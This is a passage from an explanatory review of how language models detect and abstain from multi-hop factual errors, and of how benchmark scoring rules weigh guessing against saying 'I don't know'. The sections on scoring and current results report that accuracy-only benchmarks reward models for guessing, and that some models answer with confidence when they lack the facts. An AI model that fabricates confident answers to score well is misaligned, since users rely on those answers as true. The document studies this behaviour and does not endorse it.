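The table gives accuracy on Bamboogle, which is fairly easy for the strongest models, and on MuSiQue, which was the hardest dataset for them.

| Model | Bamboogle: direct | Assistive | Incremental | MuSiQue: direct | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 45.5% |
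| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% | 37.2% | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 24.5% | 34.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 23.1% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.7% | 44.7% | 43.9% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.2% | 37.4% | 32.8% | 11.7% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | 35.8% | 36.6% | 12.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% |

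On Bamboogle, the six open models gained 18 to 30 percentage points from decomposition. The three commercial models gained about three points at most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost accuracy. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 did nearly eight points worse when it had to answer one isolated sub-question at a time.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already work through the steps without being told to. GPT-5.1 ran with medium reasoning effort, so even its direct answers could come after hidden reasoning. For the weaker models, the gain may come partly from writing out intermediate answers, which the direct prompt didn't allow, but neither prompt gives a model a fact it never learned.

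#### Abstaining when the answers disagree

Decomposition can still be useful for a strong model, because a difference between its direct and decomposed answers suggests that the model may be wrong. Madhwal and colleagues use this in a rule called disagreement-based abstention. If the two final answers differ in meaning, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the direct answer. For example, if the model directly answers "Vienna" to the town hall question but reaches Linz through the sub-questions, the system abstains.

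They score the rule as a detector of wrong direct answers. Precision is the share of its abstentions where the direct answer was wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong direct answers on which it abstained. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5.1 got about 130 of the 282 MuSiQue questions wrong with the direct prompt. Its direct and assistive answers disagreed on about 99 questions, and the direct answer was wrong on roughly 75 of those. Treating disagreement as a sign of error gave a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.66. When the model abstained on every disagreement, about 70% of its remaining answers were correct, up from 54% without abstention, but it also withheld roughly 24 correct answers.

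The rule had an AUROC of 0.72. For a yes-or-no rule like this, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it rejects and the share of right answers it keeps.

The table compares the methods for GPT-5.1, with F1 first and AUROC second. The "always abstain" column, calculated from the error rates, gives the F1 of a system that replies "I don't know" to everything. Such a system always has an AUROC of 0.50.

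| Dataset | Direct answers wrong | Always abstain | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" examples | Direct vs assistive | Direct vs incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15% | 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| CRAG | 35% | 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| FRAMES | 28% | 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
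| HotpotQA | 26% | 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
| Mintaka | 14% | 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.68 |

Comparing direct and assistive answers gave a higher F1 than asking "Are you sure?" on five of the six datasets, including MuSiQue (0.66 against 0.38). On CRAG, its F1 was lower (0.53 against 0.66), and the gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.66).

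When most answers are wrong, F1 is high for any method that abstains often. On MuSiQue, always abstaining would score 0.63, so most of the difference between 0.66 and 0.38 comes from how rarely GPT-5.1 reported being unsure. The effect is stronger for weak models. Qwen3 8B got 88% of the MuSiQue questions wrong, so always abstaining would have scored 0.94, higher than the 0.91 from comparing answers. For this model, comparing answers had an AUROC of 0.65, almost the same as the 0.64 from asking whether it was sure.

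AUROC is therefore the better measure, and by that measure the method has an advantage that varies in size. The largest gain was for Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, where AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.91 and the share of wrong answers caught rose from 37% to 90%. GPT-5.1's scores on Mintaka were almost the same with either method.

Madhwal and colleagues also report the ratio of correct direct answers on questions where the two prompts agree to those on questions where they disagree. This ratio reached 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, but it overstates how well agreement predicts correctness. The prompts agreed on 93% of those questions, so the ratio would be about 14 even if agreement had nothing to do with correctness.

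#### Sampling as a rival

Majority voting over seven samples did badly in this study. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, it caught only 5% of wrong answers. A majority requires only four matching answers, which is a lenient threshold. Sampling did much better when the researchers used the number of matching answers as a score, and the best threshold was six or seven.

They tested this with four models on Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampling did better than the comparison with assistive answers, with an average AUROC of 0.76 against 0.73 and an F1 of 0.67 against 0.61. For Llama 3.3 70B, sampling did clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.81. For the two Qwen models, comparing prompts did slightly better. A graded score has an advantage over a yes-or-no rule on AUROC, but the result still leaves open whether changing the prompt is better than repeating it for the strongest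 models.

Both approaches use many more tokens than asking directly. Comparing direct and assistive answers took an average of 4,702 tokens, 5.6 times the 833 used by asking directly. The incremental version took 5.9 times as many and sampling 6.5 times, while "Are you sure?" took only 1.3 times as many. Most of the extra tokens in the assistive version are input, such as instructions and examples. Its output was about 2.5 times as long as a direct answer.

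#### What a disagreement reveals

A disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. When GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different direct and decomposed (assistive) answers, both were wrong about 67% of the time. In the remaining cases, each prompt was right about equally often. Abstaining therefore makes more sense than replacing the direct answer with the decomposed one, which would gain nothing on average.

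Checking a model's answer by asking it the sub-questions sometimes leads to rejecting a correct answer. Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born, and it correctly answered 5 August 1948. When asked the sub-questions, it named the artist as Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, then gave a birth date for Parkinson. The model may have reached the correct date through a shortcut, or it may have stored who the artist was but failed to produce the name when asked.

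Intermediate answers can also reveal a missing step that isn't apparent from the direct answer. When asked directly for the father of the father of Anwer Ali, an obscure historical figure, the same model answered "the grandfather of Anwer Ali". In the decomposed version, it answered "Unknown" at the first step, even though the prompt had told it to always answer. Disagreement-based abstention doesn't use this information, because it compares only the final answers and replies only "I don't know".

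#### The need for a good plan

The method also depends on having the right sub-questions. A faulty decomposition yields sub-questions that amount to a different question, so it can produce a disagreement even when the model knows every fact. The main experiments ruled this out by using hand-checked decompositions, but a deployed system would have to write its own.

To see how hard that is, the researchers had Qwen2.5 72B write decompositions and inspected 120 of them. They judged 103 (86%) valid. They didn't run the abstention rule on these decompositions, so the effect of the faulty ones is unknown. They expect weaker models to write worse decompositions. A simple question like the one about the town hall should be easier to decompose than one that requires a long or branching chain.

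### Errors that the model repeats

The rule's most serious limitation is that it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives both times. GPT-5.1 got 35% of the CRAG questions wrong, but its direct and assistive answers disagreed on only 18% of the questions. The rule caught 40% of the errors, and it could have caught only about half even if every disagreement had been on a wrong answer.

Asking the model "Are you sure?" caught some errors that the comparison missed. Abstaining when either check indicated doubt gave an F1 of 0.75 on CRAG, higher than either check alone. But on Bamboogle, the combination lowered F1 from 0.73 to 0.67 because it caused more unnecessary abstentions.

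Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all meant the same wrong thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. Self-consistent errors could therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

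Semantic entropy is almost certain to fail on self-consistent errors, since it treats agreement among answers as a sign of correctness. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. When the model was asked to judge its own answer, the AUROC fell less, from 0.80 to 0.68, which fits the finding that "Are you sure?" can catch errors that stay the same across prompts. Asking doesn't always work, because models can be confidently wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found confident errors even where the model had the correct knowledge, and *HACK* (2025) describes models' self-reported certainty as often unreliable.

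A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers into another and trained a detector on the activations of both, which improved detection of these errors for every model they tested. Asking another model the same question would be easier.

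In a chain, however, a model can give the same final answer every time for two different reasons. It may have learned the wrong architect, in which case it will name that person each time with apparent confidence. Or it may guess a different architect each time and still answer Vienna. Another model could also answer Vienna by way of yet another architect. Comparing the architects' names would reveal the guessing, but not a false fact that the model had learned.

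### Carrying uncertainty from hop to hop

Several methods measure uncertainty at each step, but most combine the results into one score for the whole run. *SAUP* (2024) weights the uncertainty of each step in an AI agent's work, then combines them. The method relies on accurate estimates for the individual steps, and the version that learns its weights needs examples labelled by hand.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. Applied to the town hall, their equation is roughly:

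uncertainty about the city = uncertainty once the architect is fixed + uncertainty inherited from the choice of architect

In the ten runs above, the model gave each architect only one birthplace. The city was certain once the model had named an architect, so a check at the last step alone would have found nothing wrong. The cities' entropy of 0.50 came entirely from the choice of architect.

Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of steps. Duan and colleagues instead follow a few sequences, sample alternatives at each step, and estimate it from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differ. Differing guesses about the architect would raise the score even if most led to Vienna. In tests that included search agents answering HotpotQA questions, the combined score's AUROC was 2.3% to 11% higher than that of methods designed for single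 answers. The score can flag a doubtful run, but these results don't show whether it can identify the faulty hop.

Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, built a network with one node for each stage of a search system: planning, evaluating the evidence and writing the answer. The network treats the system as reliable only if all three stages are reliable. On 200 HotpotQA questions, its AUROC was 0.716 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.724 for GPT-4.1 Nano. The answer-writing stage alone, which used the probability of a "yes" to "Are you sure?", scored 0.699 and 0.715. On StrategyQA, adding the other stages made the result worse. The network can trace a problem only to a stage such as planning, and one stage may cover several hops.

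*SupportChain* (2026) also estimates reliability for whole chains and uses the estimates to choose which questions to answer. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) locates individual uncertain steps in written reasoning, including correct steps that the model might get wrong on another attempt. This method needs access to the model's internals.

#### Finding the faulty hop

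Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether sampled answers can identify the failed step. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the correct sub-questions from MuSiQue, along with the documents, and sampled ten answers to each sub-question. For later hops, they repeated this for every earlier answer the model had produced. They then calculated confidence in the final answer by multiplying the probabilities along each chain and adding the results for chains that ended in the same answer.

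This calculation gave an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.766 for sampling whole answers with written reasoning. For the town hall, it would still give Vienna a confidence of 0.8, because it adds up the confidence from every architect who leads to Vienna. The sign of a missing step is the low confidence at the first hop, where no name scores above 0.3.

Liu and colleagues tested these hop-level scores on questions with wrong final answers. They defined the faulty hop as the first one the model got wrong after correctly answering every hop it depended on. The intermediate hop with the lowest confidence was the faulty one 70% of the time. That is useful, but the chains are short, and a random choice between two hops would be right half the time. The test also included only wrong answers, whereas a deployed system would first have to identify which answers might be wrong.

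The method has other weaknesses:

- On four-hop questions, its answers were less accurate than those from ordinary sampling, apparently because early mistakes fed into later steps.
- With Qwen3 32B, it had no advantage over ordinary sampling.
- On 446 questions where the model made mistakes in linking the sub-questions, using its links instead of the correct ones lowered AUROC from 0.755 to 0.738.
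- It needed about 41 sampled replies per question on average, and more for longer chains.

The model had documents, so many of its errors were probably failures to find or read the right passage. Without documents, the equivalent test would be to ask "Who designed the town hall of X?" ten times and stop if the names vary. This would catch a model that answers Brenner three times and Wagner three times, and the reply could name the architect as the missing fact. It would also take far less computation than sampling the whole chain, because there would be no need to ask for the birthplaces of guessed architects.

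## How do scoring rules value a refusal against a guess?

Most of the best-known benchmarks score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Other scoring rules deduct points for errors, and the larger the penalty, the more confident a model should be before it answers. The choice of rule can change which model ranks first. On a leading test of closed-book knowledge, the most accurate model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on roughly two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right.

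### Accuracy and guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose a question depends on who designed the town hall of X, and the model doesn't know. If it replies "I don't know", it scores zero. If it guesses, it scores one if right and zero if wrong. Guessing therefore can't lower its score, and raises it on average if the guess has any chance of being right.

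Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models still invent facts. They call a grader binary if it scores every reply one or zero and always scores an abstention zero. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best reply under a binary grader. A model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

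They then checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with an invented fact.

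Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% has no calibration error.

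### Where the guesses come from

Scoring can only reward guesses that a model is inclined to make. Kalai and colleagues trace that inclination to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They imagine a classifier that has to separate valid statements from errors, in an even mixture of the two. Any language model can do this job if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives the statement a high enough probability. They prove that, apart from some correction terms that are often small:

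rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements

Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. Every correct birthday has 364 equally plausible incorrect alternatives, and a model that wasn't trained on the date cannot tell which is correct. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Kalai, one of their group, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

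In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The designer of a small town's hall is probably one of these facts, and would be even if the training text contained no errors.

This bound applies to models straight after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Developers try to teach models to abstain in later training. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores undermine this effort, because developers use benchmark results to choose their data, methods and models.

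That last step is plausible, but neither version of the paper tests it by training models under different scoring rules and checking whether those trained for accuracy invent more answers. Commercial pressure to seem helpful could also lead models to invent answers.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and to tell the model what the penalty is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

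expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means that p must be greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms in p gives:

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

A scoring rule can make a model answer only above a chosen confidence t by setting the penalty for a wrong answer at L = t ÷ (1 − t). The threshold for answering, L ÷ (1 + L), then equals t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint.) Accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

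Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores 0.75 points, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

#### Applying the rule to a chain

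The three-hop question about the river had a 0.405 chance of a right answer, the product of its hop chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The table gives the average score per question for a model that always answers such questions and for one that answers only when it knows the architect. The second model answers half of the questions and gets 81% of those right. The figures assume that a wrong architect never leads to the right river. A model that always abstains scores zero in every row.

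| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Always answers | Answers only when it knows the architect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.19 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.38 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.95 | −0.45 |

If the model can't tell which architects it knows, it should answer as long as the penalty for an error is less than about 0.68 points. Above that, it should abstain on all of these questions, including those it would have answered correctly. A model that can detect the missing step scores higher than that under every penalty up to 3. Under accuracy scoring, both models score 0.405, so detecting the missing step doesn't improve the score.

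Chains also require more confidence at each step than single questions do. If the hops are independent, confidence in a chain of k hops exceeds the threshold t only when the geometric mean of the confidence in each hop exceeds t^(1/k). For three hops, this mean must be above 79% under a penalty of 1 and above 91% under a penalty of 3. Under a penalty of 3, a model that is 90% sure of every hop should therefore answer a two-hop question, where its overall confidence is 81%, but decline a three-hop question, where it is 73%.

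#### What a penalty can't do

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the earlier example of ten sampled runs, the model guessed six different architects but answered "Vienna" eight times. If it used that 80% as its confidence, it would answer "Vienna" even under a penalty of 3.

A penalty also applies only to the final answer. Suppose the question is which country the architect was born in, and nine in ten architects of Austrian town halls were born in Austria. A model that cannot identify the hall's architect could invent the name Karl Brenner, answer "Austria" and gain 0.6 points on average under a penalty of 3. The penalty therefore discourages inventing a bridge entity only when doing so tends to make the final answer wrong.

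### SimpleQA, CRAG and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those the model attempted. This simplifies to:

F = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

This F-score has the same form as the F1 used earlier to score detectors of wrong answers, but here it scores the answers themselves. One more attempt with probability p of being right adds, on average, 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score whenever p is greater than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.5 gains from any answer that is more than 25% likely to be right, so it should answer the river question. Even a nearly perfect model never needs more than 50% confidence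 to gain from answering. According to Kalai and colleagues, people often report plain accuracy for SimpleQA, against its creators' intentions.

CRAG, a benchmark that Meta built for systems that look up documents, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor flaws, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The overall score is the average. If an answer can only be right or wrong, guessing scores better on average than refusing when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right.

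AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Another model grades the replies as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main result is the net score:

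net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

It runs from −100 to 100, and as in CRAG, a wrong answer cancels out a right one. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the replies that weren't correct. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are false. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates in the original test, at 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right. About 22% of its replies were wrong, more than were right.

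A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. That score would have placed it fourth among 36 models in the original test, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. They add that no model came close to declining every question, since the most cautious one attempted 42% of them.

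### A worked example

Suppose we give three models the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, model B declines half, and model C answers only when its confidence is very high. The last row shows a system that always declines.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | F-score | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 0.45 | −10 | −120 | 100% |
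| B | 38 | 12 | 50 | 38% | 0.51 | 26 | 2 | 19% |
| C | 20 | 2 | 78 | 20% | 0.33 | 18 | 14 | 2.5% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

System A ranks first on accuracy, B on F-score and net score, and C once the penalty for an error reaches 3 points. The useless system ranks first on hallucination rate.

The ranking of A, B and C depends on the penalty for an error. A ranks above B only if the penalty is less than about 0.16 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 14%. B ranks above C up to a penalty of 1.8 points, or a threshold of 64%. B is clearly the better choice for a pub quiz, but C is probably better for a question about a drug dose, where A would be dangerous.

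### Current results

Artificial Analysis launched a new version of its benchmark in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the three leading models on each measure. The labels in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons.

| Place | Net score | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% |
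| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% | Command A+, 14% |

Google's Gemini 4 models have the two lowest hallucination rates, and Anthropic's Claude models take the top three places for accuracy. Argon has the 4% hallucination rate, while Carbon leads on net score. Argon made few errors but isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

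The published figures imply a rough breakdown of the leaders' replies. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its replies were wrong and about 10% were partly correct or abstentions. Its hallucination rate was therefore around 69%. Carbon's scores imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and abstained or answered partly on more than a third of the questions.

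Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Carbon but over four times as many wrong ones. If each wrong answer lost half a point, the two would score almost the same, at about 57 and 56. If each lost 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero. It would be misleading to call either one simply more reliable about facts, because that depends on how much a mistake harms the user.

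The hallucination rate on its own would also be misleading. Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku both gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, though on different versions of the test. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is 69% and Claude 4.5 Haiku's is 26%, mainly because the rate excludes questions answered correctly, and Fable 5.1 got many more of those.

#### More answers from newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports the company's own test on the public AA-Omniscience questions. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored a net 0.57, or 57 on the leaderboard's scale. This was slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model. The test came before version 1.1 of the benchmark removed the easier questions, so the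 score isn't comparable with the 46 for Fable 5.1.

Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The two increases were nearly equal, so the net score barely changed. If nothing else changed, about half of the additional answers were right, and at 50% accuracy, answering and declining score the same on average when each wrong answer loses 1 point. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the same change would clearly lower the score.

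An earlier Claude model shows the same tendency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Assuming the 7 points refer to the net score, accuracy must have risen by at least about 5 percentage points. The model evidently also guessed more often when it lacked the answer.

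### Does the score measure knowledge or caution?

One objection to all these scores is that they partly measure how willing a model is to answer, which a prompt can change without changing what the model knows. A, B and C in the worked example could be the same model with different instructions. C's 22 answers would then be the ones the model was surest of, B would add 28 that were right 64% of the time, and A would add another 50 that were right 14% of the time. The model would rank first or last depending on the instruction and the scoring rule.

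Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, once with the ordinary prompt and once after telling them that only correct answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess. The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 | 25% |
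| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −55 | 98% |
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 | 97% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59 | 99% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini looks more knowledgeable but far less reliable than GPT-5-mini. When a single instruction requires both models to guess, GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate rises from 25% to 98%, about the same as o4-mini's, and GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

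The objection applies to accuracy as well. On the same questions, GPT-5 answered 49% correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37%. When the prompt told both models to guess, the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 4, because Opus 4.5 had been leaving unanswered many questions that it could get right.

When GPT-5-mini was instructed to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6, so fewer than one in ten of its additional guesses were correct. It had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer. A model that declined as many questions at random would have lost many more correct answers, and a good scoring rule should reward a model for choosing well which questions to decline.

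#### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues respond that the question should state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, and that each model should be tested under several penalties for wrong answers. No model then gains an advantage just because its level of caution happens to suit an unstated penalty. A good model should do well under all the penalties, because it answers more often when the penalty is low and less often when it is high.

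To see how this changes incentives, they tested a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows the scores without and with this check. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, it gave no penalty for errors under accuracy and the equivalent of a penalty of 1 under the net score.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
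|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

When the prompt didn't state the rule, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, it cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

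When the scoring rule was stated, the method improved every score, but the gains in accuracy came from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The result shows that a developer can use a second answer to improve the score under any stated rule, but not that the same abstention method improves accuracy.

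Stating the penalty also improved the models' net scores without any check, most of all for Grok 4, whose score rose from 2 to 22. Under stated penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models without the check scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Because the penalty was stated, misjudged stakes can't explain these scores, and Kalai and colleagues take them as a sign of strong overconfidence.

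#### The case for leaving the penalty out

The researchers concede that tests that don't state a scoring rule are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Someone who asks about the town hall gets the level of caution the developer has trained into the model. For that person, a score under an ordinary prompt is informative even though it reflects both knowledge and caution. A hallucination rate is also informative if the reader sees the accuracy with it.

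A fixed penalty for wrong answers can't suit every use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's load limit. They consider the net score, with its 50% threshold, better than scoring without a penalty, but not right for every situation.

AA-Omniscience falls between the two approaches. Its prompt instructs models to make clear when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify how much better, so each model has to choose its own threshold for answering. The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.1 could therefore come partly from how they interpret that instruction. Running both with a stated penalty for wrong answers would show how much of the gap remains. Measures such as AUROC avoid this problem because they don't depend on a threshold, but they need a confidence score for every answer and don't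 show what a user will receive.

### Tests with multi-hop questions

Of the three benchmarks with a score that penalises errors, only CRAG has a category for multi-hop questions. The questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask for single facts, such as the years someone was vice president or the case that settled a point of law. A few of these may need an unstated intermediate step, but neither benchmark reports results for them separately. MuSR, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, tests multi-step reasoning but scores only accuracy.

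CRAG's questions were designed for systems with access to documents, so the leaderboard results above don't show how a model scores when it must recall a chain of facts from memory. HopRefusalBench uses chains and separates abstentions that give the right reason from other replies, but all its questions are unanswerable.

The same rules can be applied to real multi-step questions using the closed-book MuSiQue results from Madhwal and colleagues. By abstaining whenever its direct and assistive answers disagreed, GPT-5.1 lost about 24 right answers but avoided about 75 wrong ones.

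| Scoring rule | Always answers | Abstains on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 45% |
| F-score | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Net score | 8 | 26 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −84 | −13 |

When GPT-5.1 abstains on disagreement, its accuracy falls by 9 points, its F-score barely changes, and its net score more than triples. With a penalty of 3, abstaining improves the score a lot but leaves it below zero, so GPT-5.1 would still score higher by declining every question.

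## How should hedged and partly correct answers be graded?

Some benchmarks count a hedged guess as a wrong answer, while others count it as an abstention. Most graders also give full marks for a correct final answer, such as the right city, even when the model invented an earlier step, such as the architect. Grading each step would catch the invention, but it takes more work and introduces new grading errors. Words like "probably" are informative because answers that contain them are wrong more often, but in a recent test two models left them out of most of their wrong answers.

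### Four replies under existing rules

The reference answer to the town hall question is "Graz". Suppose four models reply as follows:

- Hedged guess: "Probably Vienna, but I'm not certain."
- Abstention that names the gap: "I don't know who designed the town hall of X, so I can't say where the architect was born."
- Right city, invented architect: "Karl Brenner, who was born in Graz, designed the town hall of X."
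- Right architect, no city: "Ida Lorenz designed the town hall of X, but I don't know where she was born."

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) publishes the instructions given to the language model that grades SimpleQA replies. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revises them for a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write a short overview of a person, work or other subject that must include three requested facts. Each correct fact earns a point. A reply that abstains earns one point in total, and a reply that seems to describe the wrong subject earns none.

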